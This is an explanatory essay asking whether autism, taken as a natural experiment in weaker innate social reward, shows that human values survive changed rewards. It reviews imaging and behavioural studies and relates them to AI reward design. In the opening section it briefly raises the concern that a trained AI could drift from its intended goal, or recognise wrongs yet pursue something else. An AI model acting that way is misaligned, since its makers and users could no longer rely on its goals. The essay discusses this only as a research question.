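# Autism, altered social reward and the robustness of human values

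## The argument from autism to robust values

Value robustness is the degree to which a person's learned values stay the same when the rewards built into the brain are different. A newborn responds to warmth, milk and pain, while the adult it becomes may care about honesty, a daughter's exams or the state of a river. Psychologists and neuroscientists cannot yet trace in detail how those early responses lead to adult values. Researchers who work on giving artificial intelligence (AI) acceptable goals have taken up the question of value robustness because they choose the rewards from which an AI learns and want to know how exact that choice has to be.

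It would be unethical to alter an infant's rewards to test how much human values depend on them, but some of the ways people differ from birth may serve as natural experiments. Autism looks like one because, according to the influential social motivation hypothesis, autistic people find social contact less rewarding from early in life. If the hypothesis is right, and autistic people nevertheless come to hold much the same values as everyone else, then human values would seem not to depend on a finely tuned set of social rewards. Every step of this argument is open to dispute.

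### Innate reward, reward functions and learned values

An innate reward is a signal that the brain produces without having learned to and that reinforces whatever led to it. Examples include relief from pain and the taste of sugar to a hungry child. A reward function is the rule that assigns reward to situations in a learning system. Genes set this rule in a brain, and a programmer sets it in a machine. A learned value is something a person has come to care about through experience and would stand by on reflection.

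Suppose a four-year-old girl bakes with her grandfather on Saturday mornings. At first her brain rewards the sweetness of the batter, and this makes her more likely to repeat whatever came before it, such as dragging the stool to the counter or asking when he is coming. After some months she looks forward to the mornings themselves. Thirty years later she still bakes on Saturdays, mostly for the neighbours. She has more or less lost her taste for sugar, but she would grieve if her grandfather's recipe book burned. Her genes made sweet tastes rewarding, but they could not have specified anything about recipe books. They probably also made her grandfather's attention and laughter rewarding. These are examples of social reward, which is reward from other people, including their company, attention, approval or happiness. Even in an invented case, it is hard to settle how much of her adult attachment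 came from the sugar and how much from the social reward.

Computer scientists have a precise version of the learning step. In temporal-difference learning, a method for training machines by reward, the learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it by an error term:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the predicted reward from a given moment onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the stool reliably comes before the batter, the prediction attached to the stool rises until the stool itself is welcome. According to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error, so the comparison between brains and reward-trained machines has some basis in physiology. But V is only a forecast of reward, not a value in the sense of something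 a person stands by, and treating the two as the same assumes an answer to the question at issue.

The difference between what people value and what rewards them is clearest when someone offers reward on its own. Suppose a surgeon could fit the woman with an electrode that stimulated her reward circuits all day, on condition that she never baked or saw her neighbours again. Most people recoil from this idea, which AI researchers call wireheading. *What’s the Relationship Between “Human Values” and the Brain’s Reward System?* suggests that a person's present values are strategies that earned reward in particular contexts, and that the circuits behind them tend to preserve themselves by steering the person away from experiences that would replace them. This conjecture has no experimental support, and drug addiction is a difficult case for it, since people who have experienced a strong direct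 reward often do reorganise their lives around it. Still, it is a reason to think that values can persist without the rewards that formed them. Autism might help with a separate question, which is whether different innate rewards would have formed the same values in the first place.

### What autism is and how clinicians diagnose it

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition that clinicians diagnose by differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour, focused interests or sensory differences. There is no definitive medical test, as CNN's *Autism Fast Facts* (2026) notes, and clinicians rely on observing a child's development. Structured assessments such as the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule help, but in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues found a documented autism test for 66.5% of the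 autistic eight-year-olds they counted, and for only 24.7% in New Jersey. The median age at the earliest known diagnosis was 47 months.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official American figure for 2022, which was 32.2 autistic children per 1,000 eight-year-olds, or one in 31, across 16 sites. The rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in California, and differences in how thoroughly each site identifies autistic children probably explain much of that spread. The CDC counted children as autistic if their records contained any of a diagnostic statement, an eligibility for autism special education or a diagnostic code, and only 34.6% of those counted had all three. The sites are not a nationally representative sample, as CBS News notes in *Autism rate rises to 3% of children in CDC study*.

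The people counted in this figure differ widely. Shaw and colleagues classified 39.6% of the autistic eight-year-olds with recorded cognitive ability as having an intellectual disability. The diagnostic criteria have also changed. Joseph Buxbaum, who directs an autism research centre at Mount Sinai in New York, told SAN's *Are more children developing autism, or are doctors diagnosing it differently?* that when autism was first described in 1943, clinicians generally reserved the term for children with profound communication impairments and significant intellectual disabilities. In 2013 the American diagnostic manual merged several diagnoses, including Asperger syndrome, into a single autism spectrum disorder.

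Autism is a broad diagnosis, so a study of what autistic people value may hold for its participants but be weak evidence about other autistic people. A study that uses a long questionnaire about fairness leaves out people who cannot complete it, and a study from the 1980s drew on a narrower group than one from the 2020s.

The diagnosis does not measure reward, either. One of the signs that CNN lists from the CDC, having no interest in forming friendships with peers, comes close. But a child may avoid other children because their company gives little pleasure, because the playground is painfully loud, or because earlier attempts went badly. The sign can be recorded in all three cases, so by itself it tells an observer nothing about the child's reward function.

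### Pope's argument from blindness

The argument arose from a debate about evolution. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, had written a post criticising his colleagues' plans for keeping an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) directed at the goals its makers intended. He expected such a system's abilities to outrun its training, and the system then to abandon the goal it had been trained on for another. He compared it to human beings, who "wandered off and invented birth control". Natural selection favoured reproduction for millions of years, yet it produced a species that deliberately prevents it. On this view, a mind can easily come to want something other than what its training rewarded.

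Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, replied in a comment under the post that this was the wrong comparison. He argued that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping a learning process and reward circuits that then produced each person's goals in a particular environment. Training an AI, in his view, is much more like that learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Human learning also supplies more evidence, because the species evolved once, whereas billions of people have grown up with slightly different circuits and surroundings. As evidence about how training relates to goals, Pope gave human learning about 66% of the weight, evolution 4% and everything else, including machine-learning results, 30%, though he said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. He thought the human evidence showed a fairly straightforward relation, in which people who grew up enjoying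 the company of dogs tend not to want a future without dogs.

Another commenter objected that the billions of cases are less varied than they look. Reward circuitry and brain architecture hardly differ between people, so human cases provide evidence about the effects of changing the environment but almost none about changing the reward function. The designers of an AI would still have to search for suitable rewards, and that search would look a lot like evolution. In the dog example, affection for dogs carries over into adult values only because compassion is already part of the human reward circuitry.

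Pope answered with the example of people blind from birth. They lack many innate rewards connected with vision, and their brains put the visual cortex to other uses, yet they end up with human values. He added that evolution probably had no chance to build a mechanism to correct their values, because blindness was so damaging to survival in ancestral conditions that few blind people would have left descendants. He concluded that the formation of human values "can't be that sensitive" to delicate parameters of the learning process or the reward circuitry. In response to the point about compassion, he said that reward circuits cannot implement compassion directly and can only reward actions that compassion probably drove. He thought someone with slightly stronger rewards for contact with dogs would like dogs slightly more, rather than develop a grotesque obsession with them.

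Blindness does answer the claim that reward circuitry never varies in ways that matter, since nobody doubts that an infant without sight gets no reward from seeing. It is less clear how much this shows about values, because a blind infant still hears a parent's voice, feels skin and warmth, and is soothed when crying. If kindness develops from experiences like these, blindness doesn't remove its source. The example also involves only missing rewards, so it doesn't show what a child would come to value if their brain rewarded something new and unpleasant, such as other people's pain. Pope granted that human variation covers only a small region of the possible reward functions and learning processes, though he thought evolution covered an even smaller one.

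### Why autism would be a closer test

If the commenter was right that human decency rests on compassion built into the reward circuitry, then varying the visual rewards would not disturb it, but varying the social rewards might. The natural next step is to look for people whose social rewards are different. According to the social motivation hypothesis, autistic people's are. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's innate drives might inform AI design, has brought autism into the wider debate for a related purpose.

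Pope's example, however, is blindness, not autism, and his reasoning does not carry over to autism without further support. Everyone accepts that blind infants lack visual reward, whereas the claim that autistic infants have weaker social reward is a scientific hypothesis with critics. The evolutionary argument also transfers badly. Blindness may have reduced survival too much in ancestral conditions for selection to produce any compensation, but nobody has shown the same of autism. CBS News reports that scientists have linked up to 90% of autism to genetic traits, and variants that contribute to autism may well have been present in human populations for a very long time. If so, evolution has had ample opportunity to produce routes to shared values that work for both autistic and non-autistic children. That would be reassuring about people, but it would be poor evidence about a machine, because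 its reward function has no such evolutionary history.

Autism is therefore the more relevant but less certain case. The extension to autism needs its own defence, and it helps to set out exactly what must be true for it to hold.

### The four premises

1. Autism involves a substantial alteration of social reward.
2. The alteration is present early and does not result from experience.
3. Autistic people hold broadly human values.
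4. Nothing else that autism leaves intact explains why they do.

Conclusion: human values survive substantial changes to innate social reward.

The argument depends on the difference in premise 1 being substantial. Researchers compare groups, and two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap. A small average difference would make autism a weak test of whether values are robust to changes in social reward. Social reward also has several forms. Someone may care little for praise or parties and still take great pleasure in a friend's happiness, and a laboratory task that rewards participants with pictures of smiling strangers would not detect that pleasure.

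The argument includes premise 2 because its conclusion concerns innate reward. A teenager whom classmates have mocked for ten years may well find company unrewarding, but that response is learned. Timing also matters, because a change at age twelve would come after many values had formed. The strong genetic contribution to autism is consistent with an early origin, but it does not show what the genes alter. They might affect hearing or attention, and the difference in social reward might develop later, from living among people who are hard to read and who respond badly.

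Premise 3 concerns whether autistic people's values fall within the range found among non-autistic people, who themselves disagree about religion, loyalty, animals and much else. It does not question whether autistic people's values are human values, which they plainly are, since autistic people are human. If the two groups differed on average in some values, that would be evidence that innate reward shapes values, but it would not show that either group's values were wrong.

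Most of the difficulty lies in premise 4. In Pope's picture, a person's learned values are V = F(R, L, E), where R is the reward function, L the learning process and E the environment. To show that values are robust to changes in reward, an experimenter would change R, hold L and E fixed, and find V nearly unchanged. Autism does not hold L and E fixed. Autistic people often differ in perception and attention, which are part of L, and adults may treat an autistic child differently, for instance by spelling out rules that other children pick up without being told. These differences could make autistic people's values less similar to other people's, or they could offset the effect of altered reward. If they offset it, the similarity that premise 3 describes would result from compensation, and a learner without that compensation might end up with different values.

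The reward function itself may also contain redundancy. Suppose autism weakens the pleasure of company but leaves untouched the distress that most people feel when they see someone hurt. Shared values would then show that the first reward is dispensable while the second remains, but not that both are dispensable. The conclusion holds as stated only if the altered rewards are the ones on which values would otherwise depend. Pope's blindness argument has a wider version of the same gap.

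### Four things "values survive" could mean

The conclusion also depends on what "human values" means. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay drawing on neuroscience and machine learning, calls the term almost intentionally nebulous and asks what kind of thing a value is supposed to be. The argument from autism requires separating at least four meanings of the term. The example of a manager humiliating a junior employee in front of a meeting can illustrate each of them.

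In the least demanding sense, values might survive if people recognise the same wrongs. Autistic and non-autistic observers who are asked about the scene agree that the manager acted badly, and perhaps that it would have been bad even if company policy had allowed it. But a learned value is something a person cares about, and someone can correctly classify an act as wrong without minding it.

Or people might rank their values alike. Two observers can both disapprove of the manager, while one thinks loyalty to the firm is a reason to keep quiet and the other thinks fairness to the employee outweighs it. They recognise the same considerations but rank them differently, and over a lifetime that ranking probably affects a person's decisions more than which considerations they recognise.

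A third reading is that people act alike. The evidence is what observers do, such as whether they speak up in the meeting or go to see the employee afterwards. Conduct is the hardest evidence to fake, but it can be hard to infer a person's values from it. An autistic colleague who stays silent may be unsure whether the manager was joking, or unable to find words quickly in a crowded room. A non-autistic colleague who speaks up may want the others' admiration.

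Finally, people might act from the same motives, but similar behavior doesn't show that they do. One observer goes to the employee because seeing his face was painful, another because the manager broke a rule that ought to bind everyone. Their behavior is the same here, but it may differ if, for example, the victim hides his distress or the rule itself is cruel.

These readings can hold in almost any combination, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Pope's phrase, that blind people end up with human values, suggests something close to all four at once. Recognition alone is not enough to reassure someone about an AI, because a system can label wrongs correctly and still pursue something else. Similar conduct would be more reassuring, but only for situations like those in which it has already been observed. Predicting what a mind will do in untested circumstances requires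 knowing something about its motives, which are the hardest of the four to observe in anyone, autistic or not.

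## The social motivation hypothesis

Premise 1 of the argument from autism rests mainly on the social motivation hypothesis, which also claims that weak social reward early in life causes many of the social differences seen in autism. Geraldine Dawson and colleagues published a version of it in 2005. Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, then brought together evidence from psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology for the version most researchers now test. They meant it to explain only social differences, and acknowledged that it does not explain repetitive behaviour, focused interests or the unusual abilities of some autistic people.

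### Orienting, seeking and maintaining

Chevallier and colleagues divide social motivation into three components. The first, social orienting, is the tendency to notice and look at people before other things. Infants prefer face-like patterns to scrambled ones, and adults detect changes in faces better than changes in objects. When researchers showed autistic children photographs of scenes such as friends chatting, the children looked more at the background than at the people.

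Social seeking and liking covers the effort people make to be with others and the pleasure they take in it. Toddlers who can get a reward either alone or with a partner strongly prefer to do it with a partner. In one experiment, an adult and a child bounced a ball on a trampoline, each moving one end of the trampoline, until the adult stopped playing. Autistic children were less likely than other children to try to get her to start again. This is the component that corresponds to social reward, and premise 1 of the argument is about it.

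Social maintaining means working to keep a relationship going, for example by waving goodbye, hiding disappointment at a present or trying to win approval. Chevallier and colleagues collected evidence that autistic people make fewer spontaneous gestures of greeting and farewell.

A person can differ in one component without differing in the others. Someone who finds eye contact uncomfortable may look away from a friend's face and still enjoy the conversation. Someone else may leave without saying goodbye after an evening they would happily repeat. Where autistic people look and how they greet others are therefore only indirect evidence of how rewarding they find company.

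The hypothesis is also narrower than its name suggests, since it excludes attachment to parents and sexual desire. Chevallier and colleagues think natural selection favoured social motivation because humans depend so heavily on collaboration. Aché hunters in South America come back with nothing from about 40% of their hunts, and Hadza hunters in East Africa from over 90%, so a hunter often eats only because others share. Attachment and sexual desire arose under different, older pressures, and on this account they are separate systems that autism leaves intact. Autistic children respond to separation from a parent, and to the reunion, much as other children do, and surveys find that autistic people want romantic relationships.

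If that is right, a young autistic child still gets the usual reward from the people who feed, comfort and teach them. Children probably first learn to care about other people in those relationships. Shared values in adulthood could then depend on a part of social reward that autism never altered, which is the kind of redundancy premise 4 has to exclude.

### From weak reward to different skills

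Under this hypothesis, a small early difference could have large effects later in development. Suppose an infant finds faces, voices and play slightly less rewarding than usual. She looks at people somewhat less and at other things somewhat more. When her father struggles with the lid of a jar, another child might watch his face and see effort, irritation and relief within a few seconds, while she watches the lid. She misses thousands of such moments in a year. By the time she starts school, she has had less practice at reading expressions, guessing intentions and taking turns in conversation, and she finds these things harder. A 2012 review, *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, adds a feedback loop in which a child with little motivation to join in misses the activities that build social skill, and the poorer social experience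 compounds the original difference.

An older view reverses the order of events. For about three decades, the most prominent explanation of autism's social features was a difference in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. On this view, a child who cannot tell what people are thinking finds them confusing and gradually loses interest in them. Researchers usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task, in which a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, sees another person move the toy, and then predicts where the first person will look for it. Both the older view and the social motivation hypothesis fit an eight-year-old who has few friends and fails these tasks, and they disagree only about which difference came first. This matters for value robustness because if low interest in people results from years of confusion,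 it is a product of experience and premise 2 is false.

Chevallier and colleagues derived several predictions to distinguish the two accounts. If motivation comes first, nearly all autistic people should show low social motivation, while only some should have trouble with theory of mind. Many autistic children and adults do pass false-belief tasks, which counts against theory of mind as the universal cause. But clinicians diagnose autism partly by social differences, so finding them in everyone with the diagnosis is unsurprising. Chevallier and colleagues themselves wondered whether the hypothesis applies to the autistic people whom clinicians call "active-but-odd", who seem to want company quite a lot.

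If the hypothesis is right, low social motivation should also appear earlier in life than differences in theory of mind. Differences in attention to people seem to appear early, but when Chevallier and colleagues wrote, nobody had tried the newer infant tests of theory of mind with very young autistic children. In 2019, *Development of the Stanford Social Dimensions Scale* still called for longitudinal studies to establish the direction of causation.

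Evidence from outside autism supports the later steps in the hypothesis. Non-autistic infants who pay more attention to people tend to have better theory of mind before they start school, and some children who grew up in severely deprived Romanian institutions developed features resembling autism. These cases suggest that a shortage of social experience can alter social skill. They are not evidence about the first step, because the Romanian children lacked people to learn from, and nobody supposes they were born finding people unrewarding.

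The best evidence against the older view comes from experiments that raise people's attention to social information. Some autistic adults showed no sign in their eye movements of tracking a character's false belief, but they did as well as non-autistic adults once the experimenter told them what to work out. Autistic children who seldom follow another person's gaze do follow it when its direction helps them solve a task. Autistic children also match faces to emotional voices better when the faces and voices belong to adults they know.

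These results are hard to reconcile with the proposed chain, in which missed practice leaves a person with less skill. The adults in the false-belief experiment evidently had the skill but did not use it unprompted. The start of the chain also presents a difficulty, because infants do most of their social learning with their parents, and Chevallier and colleagues hold that autistic children's attachment to their parents is typical. They would have to explain why an infant with typical attachment to her parents learns less from them.

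### Wanting and liking in the brain

Psychologists divide reward into "wanting", the pull toward something, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but people may keep opening an app they no longer enjoy. An autistic person who loves seeing friends but rarely thinks to call them would have low wanting and ordinary liking. Clinicians who saw only how often this person made plans might conclude that friendship gave them little pleasure. Babies lick their lips after a sweet drink, but this habit fades after infancy and adults show few outward signs of liking, so researchers have turned to brain imaging to separate wanting from liking.

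The circuit that Chevallier and colleagues propose has three main parts. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps direct attention to biologically important things such as eyes and faces. The ventral striatum, near the base of the forebrain, registers how strongly a person wants a reward. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, puts different rewards on a common scale so a person can choose between them. Some of the evidence comes from people with damage to the amygdala, which alters their use of eye contact and their sense of personal space. Oxytocin, a hormone that interacts with dopamine, may adjust how strongly this circuit responds to social signals. However, *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports that giving oxytocin to autistic people has had no effect or negative effects across several studies.

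The ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex also respond to money and other non-social rewards, so a difference in these regions could affect much more than social reward. Chevallier and colleagues conceded that few imaging studies had compared social with non-social reward in autism, that the results conflicted, and that no study had established whether wanting and liking were equally affected. Thirteen years later, *Translational research approach to social orienting deficits in autism* (2025) still described the brain mechanisms behind the hypothesis as unclear.

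### How a reward task works in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in nearby neurons. Researchers infer pleasure and desire from when and where this activity changes, because fMRI does not detect them. Most of the relevant studies use an incentive delay task, which separates the moment when a participant expects a prize from the moment it arrives.

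*Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders* (Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the task in which the participant lies in the scanner and sees an arrow. An upward arrow means that a fast response will earn a prize, and a horizontal arrow means that no prize is available. After a pause, the screen flashes and the participant presses a button as quickly as possible. A fast enough press after an upward arrow brings up a photograph of a smiling woman in the social version, or a two-euro or two-pound coin in the monetary version. A slow press, or any press after a horizontal arrow, brings up only a blurred picture. Each version takes five minutes and has 15 trials with a possible prize and 15 without.

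To measure wanting, the researchers subtract the brain's response to horizontal arrows from its response to upward ones. To measure liking, they subtract the response to the blurred picture on no-prize trials from the response to the smile or the coin. They then compare autistic with non-autistic participants. The decisive test of the social motivation hypothesis is whether the gap between the groups is wider for smiles than for coins. If autistic participants respond less to both prizes by the same amount, the difference isn't specific to social reward.

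Tasks that reward a quick button press with a stranger's smile test only a small part of social reward. Chevallier and colleagues suggested that the lack of powerful social rewards in these tasks may partly explain why early results conflicted. A decade later, most laboratories were still using photographs of faces.

### Is the difference specific to people?

The early studies were too small to settle the matter. The review *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* (2012) reports that in four of five imaging studies, autistic participants showed less activity in the ventral striatum than non-autistic participants for social or monetary reward. But in one study it describes, autistic adults showed less activity than non-autistic adults when they anticipated money but not faces, the reverse of what the hypothesis implies. In *Social and monetary reward processing in autism spectrum disorders*,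 Delmonte, Balsters and colleagues (2012) scanned 21 autistic and 21 non-autistic males and did find an atypical response in the striatum to smiles.

In *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism*, Lin, Rangel and Adolphs (2012) had participants choose between slot machines that showed them pleasant or unpleasant faces, or that won or lost them money. Autistic participants were worse at learning to choose the machines with social rewards than those with money, although the autistic and comparison groups did not differ significantly in how pleasant or unpleasant they rated the outcomes. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but each group had only ten people, so the study could reliably detect only very large differences between them.

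Self-reports give the clearest support for a specifically social difference. In a questionnaire study by Chevallier and colleagues, 29 autistic adolescents rated how much pleasure they expected from social and non-social situations. They expected less pleasure than non-autistic adolescents did from social situations, but not from non-social ones, and those with more marked autism expected the least from social situations. By adolescence, though, such ratings reflect past experience of other people as well as innate reward.

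*Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (Clements et al., 2018) combined 13 imaging studies, covering 259 autistic and 246 non-autistic participants. The group differences below are in d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. In part of the striatum, autistic participants responded less strongly than non-autistic participants to both social reward (d = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.41) and non-social reward (d = 0.22, 0.02 to 0.42). These differences are almost the same size, so the study gives little reason to think that the weaker response is specific to social reward. Autistic participants responded more strongly than non-autistic participants to pictures or films of focused interests (d = 0.42), though the interval was wide (0.07 to 0.78).

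Clements and colleagues also separated wanting from liking. Autistic participants showed less brain activity than non-autistic ones when they anticipated social rewards and more when they anticipated non-social rewards, and both differences reversed when the rewards arrived. Only three of the studies allowed this separation for social reward. Baumeister and colleagues set out to check the result with a much larger sample of 212 autistic and 181 non-autistic people, aged roughly 7 to 30, recruited by research centres in several European countries.

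When participants anticipated a prize, activity in the ventral striatum was lower in the autistic group for smiles and coins taken together, by 0.39 on the left side of the brain and 0.44 on the right. This gap did not differ significantly between smiles and coins. When the prize arrived, the autistic group's activity was slightly higher, by 0.23, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The groups pressed the button equally fast and accurately. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that autistic people show reduced wanting for rewards in general, and that their results do not support theories of a specifically social alteration.

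That conclusion is a little too firm on the second point, because the study could reliably detect only effects that explained at least about 1.1% of the variation. The difference between the smile gap and the coin gap explained 0.7% to 0.8%, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.10, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of reward type, though probably not a large one. All participants did the smile version first, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison between smiles and coins.

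Hedger, Dubey and Chakrabarti (2020), in *Social Orienting and Social Seeking Behaviors in ASD. A Meta Analytic Investigation*, examined behaviour instead of brain activity. In seeking tasks, people act to obtain a social reward by pressing quickly to earn a smile, pressing repeatedly to keep a face on the screen, or choosing between a film of smiling people and a film of household objects or trains. For each study, they took the gap between autistic and non-autistic participants for the social reward and subtracted the gap for the non-social one, which directly estimates how much of the difference is specific to social rewards. Across 28 comparisons, with 448 autistic and 497 non-autistic participants, this estimate was 0.24.

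The average hides large differences between studies. The figure was 0.04, effectively zero, in studies whose groups had similar non-verbal IQ, and 0.51 in the unmatched studies. Tasks with complicated instructions may have been harder for some participants for reasons unrelated to reward. The type of task also seemed to matter. Simple choices between social and non-social films gave 0.65, whereas reaction times showed no sign of a difference. None of these contrasts held up when Hedger and colleagues tested them all together, so they are more useful for guiding further experiments than for drawing firm conclusions.

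A preference for the film of trains also has two possible explanations. The autistic participant may find people less rewarding or trains more rewarding. The Transmitter's *Reward system differences may underlie multiple autism features* describes a study in which autistic children's reward regions responded much more strongly to short films about a favourite interest than to social scenes, while non-autistic children's responded about equally to both. Benjamin Yerys, who led the study, suggested that strong interests may gradually crowd out other rewards, including company. If so, an autistic child could enjoy people about as much as other children do and still choose an interest they enjoy more.

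### What a general reduction would mean

If the reduction in wanting were general, the second step of the causal chain, in which the infant turns from faces to objects, would no longer follow. *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* (2023) infers from a general reduction that infants with early signs of autism should be less motivated to engage with both the social and the non-social parts of their surroundings. An infant turns from faces to objects if faces have become less rewarding relative to objects. If both have become less rewarding in the same proportion, the balance is unchanged, and some other difference, such as unusually rewarding interests or painful noise, would have to draw her attention away from faces.

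The argument for value robustness would also be weaker if autism reduced all rewards by the same proportion. Suppose that every reward r in the temporal-difference equation falls by a fifth. Every prediction V then falls by a fifth too, so the learner still ranks its options in the same order, though it may make less effort overall because the penalty for effort hasn't changed. Finding that autistic people hold familiar values would then show very little about what happens when rewards change relative to one another, which is the change that would worry an AI designer.

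The timing of the brain response raises a further doubt. Participants learned in a training session what the arrow on the screen meant, so brain activity when it appears reflects a learned prediction, closer to V than to r. Baumeister and colleagues found the reliable difference when the arrow appeared and no reliable difference when the reward arrived. They suggested that autism might weaken the link between liking a reward and wanting the next one, which would be a difference in the learning process and not in the reward function. The slightly higher activity on delivery would fit this suggestion, since a person who predicted less reward would have a larger prediction error when it arrived, but that finding is too weak to support much. If they are right, the best imaging evidence is about L in Pope's scheme, while premise 1 is about R.

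### How large is the difference?

In the table below, a negative number means a lower value in the autistic group.

| Study and measure | Autistic / non-autistic participants | Difference (d) | Specific to social reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and colleagues: striatal response, 13 studies | 259 / 246 | −0.25 for social reward | No: −0.22 for non-social reward |
| Baumeister and colleagues: anticipation of smiles and money | 212 / 181 | −0.39 (left), −0.44 (right) | No significant difference between prizes |
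| Baumeister and colleagues: delivery of smiles and money | 205 / 174 | +0.23, not significant after correction | No significant difference between prizes |
| Hedger and colleagues: effort or choice to obtain social rewards | 448 / 497 | −0.24 | Yes, by design: non-social gap subtracted |
| Hedger and colleagues: looking at people over other things | 2,546 / 2,649 | −0.50 | Measures attention, not reward |

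The largest figure in the table, the one for looking, is probably too high. Hedger and colleagues found signs that studies with weak or null results had gone unpublished, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.35. The difference was largest (0.76) when the people on the screen were interacting with one another, and smallest (0.29) when a person on the screen seemed to address the viewer. If autistic people looked away because they found people in general unrewarding, the difference should probably be at least as large when someone addresses the viewer as when people interact with one another. Hedger and colleagues suggest that scenes with several people require more mental tracking, or that they remind autistic viewers of unpleasant experiences in groups.

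Other considerations suggest that the true differences are larger than the measured ones. Noise in a measurement makes people within each group look more varied than they are, which makes the gap between groups look smaller. If only half the variation in a scan reflected stable differences between people, a measured d of 0.4 would correspond to a true one of about 0.57. An average can also hide a minority who differ a great deal. If a quarter of autistic people had social reward 1.2 standard deviations below the usual level, and the rest did not differ, the group average would be only 0.3 lower. That minority would provide the natural experiment on which the argument depends. However, Baumeister and colleagues found no relation between activity in the ventral striatum and scores on a questionnaire of autistic traits, so high scores on such a questionnaire would be a poor way to identify that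 minority.

A reasonable estimate is that social reward is about a third of a standard deviation weaker in autistic people on average, between the 0.25 of Clements and colleagues and the roughly 0.4 of Baumeister and colleagues. The difference in average height between men and women is close to two standard deviations. Much of the difference in social reward also appears for money. The specifically social part is probably no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the studies with matched IQ are compatible with no specifically social difference. If social reward follows a bell curve in both groups, a difference of a third of a standard deviation means that the curves overlap by about 87%. In a random pair of one autistic and one non-autistic person, the non-autistic person would have the stronger social reward about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.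 Around 37% of autistic people would find social contact more rewarding than the average non-autistic person does.

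## Whether autistic people want less social contact, and from birth

A small average difference in how autistic people respond to smiles and coins does not show how much company they want in ordinary life. Parents and clinicians usually judge this by watching how a person behaves. A boy who looks at the floor while his aunt talks to him, and who never points out a passing dog, seems not to care much about people. In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, Jaswal and Akhtar (2018) challenged this inference by giving other explanations for four behaviours common in autism, and argued that the testimony of many autistic people contradicts it.

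### Four behaviours with more than one explanation

Low eye contact is the best known of the four. Some autistic people report that they struggle to follow what someone is saying while looking at the speaker. In Medical Xpress' *Autistic people do want to socialize, they may just show it differently* (2018), Akhtar suggests that looking away can therefore mean someone is trying hard to take part in the conversation. The boy may be looking at the floor because his aunt is explaining a card game and he wants to learn the rules. Cultures also differ in how much direct eye contact people make, and a child can show attachment in other ways, such as touch.

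Eye contact depends on the setting, too. Simply Psychology's *Social Attention, Physiological Arousal, And Familiarity In Autistic Children* describes a 2024 study that tracked children's gaze while they played with a real partner. Autistic and non-autistic children looked at the partner's eyes to a similar degree, and both groups looked more at partners they knew well. Bottein (2024) reviewed 14 studies of live interaction in adolescents and adults who were autistic or varied in autistic traits, and found mixed results. Participants' gaze was similar when researchers recorded only whether they looked at the face, the body or the background, but this measure cannot distinguish looking at the eyes from looking at the mouth. Most of the evidence that autistic people look less at others comes from people watching screens, so it may overstate the difference in everyday interaction.

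Pointing is harder to interpret. Children point to ask for things, such as a biscuit on a high shelf, and to share their interest in things, such as a passing dog. Autistic children point less for both purposes. If they only had less desire to share their experiences, they should still point to ask for things as often as other children do. Jaswal and Akhtar, following earlier work by Gernsbacher and colleagues, took this as a sign that autistic children have difficulty with the movement rather than less desire to share. The other two behaviours are repetitive movements, such as hand-flapping, and echolalia, the verbatim repetition of another person's words. Both can help a person stay calm or communicate. For example, a girl who repeats "Do you want a biscuit?" may be asking for one.

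Jaswal and Akhtar think misreading these behaviours does harm. Adults who expect a child to show social interest in conventional ways may treat a child who doesn't as indifferent and offer her less social contact. Part of the social difference would then come from her environment (E in Pope's scheme), even if her innate social reward were ordinary. In UC Santa Cruz's *Important new work on autism could change interventions* (2018), Jaswal recommends teaching autistic and non-autistic people to recognise each other's social signals, instead of insisting that autistic people behave as others do.

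These explanations do not show that autistic people are as interested in others as non-autistic people are. A child could look away to concentrate and also find people fairly uninteresting.

The most detailed reply, *Social motivation in autism*, comes from a website that campaigns against facilitated communication, a disputed way of helping people to spell out messages. It grants that many autistic people find eye contact unpleasant, but argues that avoiding eyes has the same effect on learning whatever the reason. An infant who avoids eyes misses information about what other people are looking at, and so misses many chances to learn what their words refer to. This is a fair defence of the later steps in the social motivation hypothesis's causal chain, but it gives up the first step, that autistic people find others unrewarding, because discomfort with eye contact could start the chain instead.

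The critique is more convincing about pointing. Many young autistic children who seldom point will take an adult by the hand and lead them to something out of reach, which is a more complicated movement than pointing. Even pointing to ask for something involves treating the other person as someone who can choose to help, so both kinds of pointing could be rarer for a social reason. But a child who doesn't habitually enlist people's help may still enjoy being with them. The diagnostic manual lists repetitive movement and echolalia separately from the social criteria, so they were already poor evidence of low social interest.

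### Whose testimony it is

Many autistic people describe a deep longing for social connection, and in the University of Virginia's *Autistic People Do Want to Socialize, They May Just Show It Differently*, Jaswal asks, "why wouldn't we believe them?" These reports should be better evidence of what people want than where they look.

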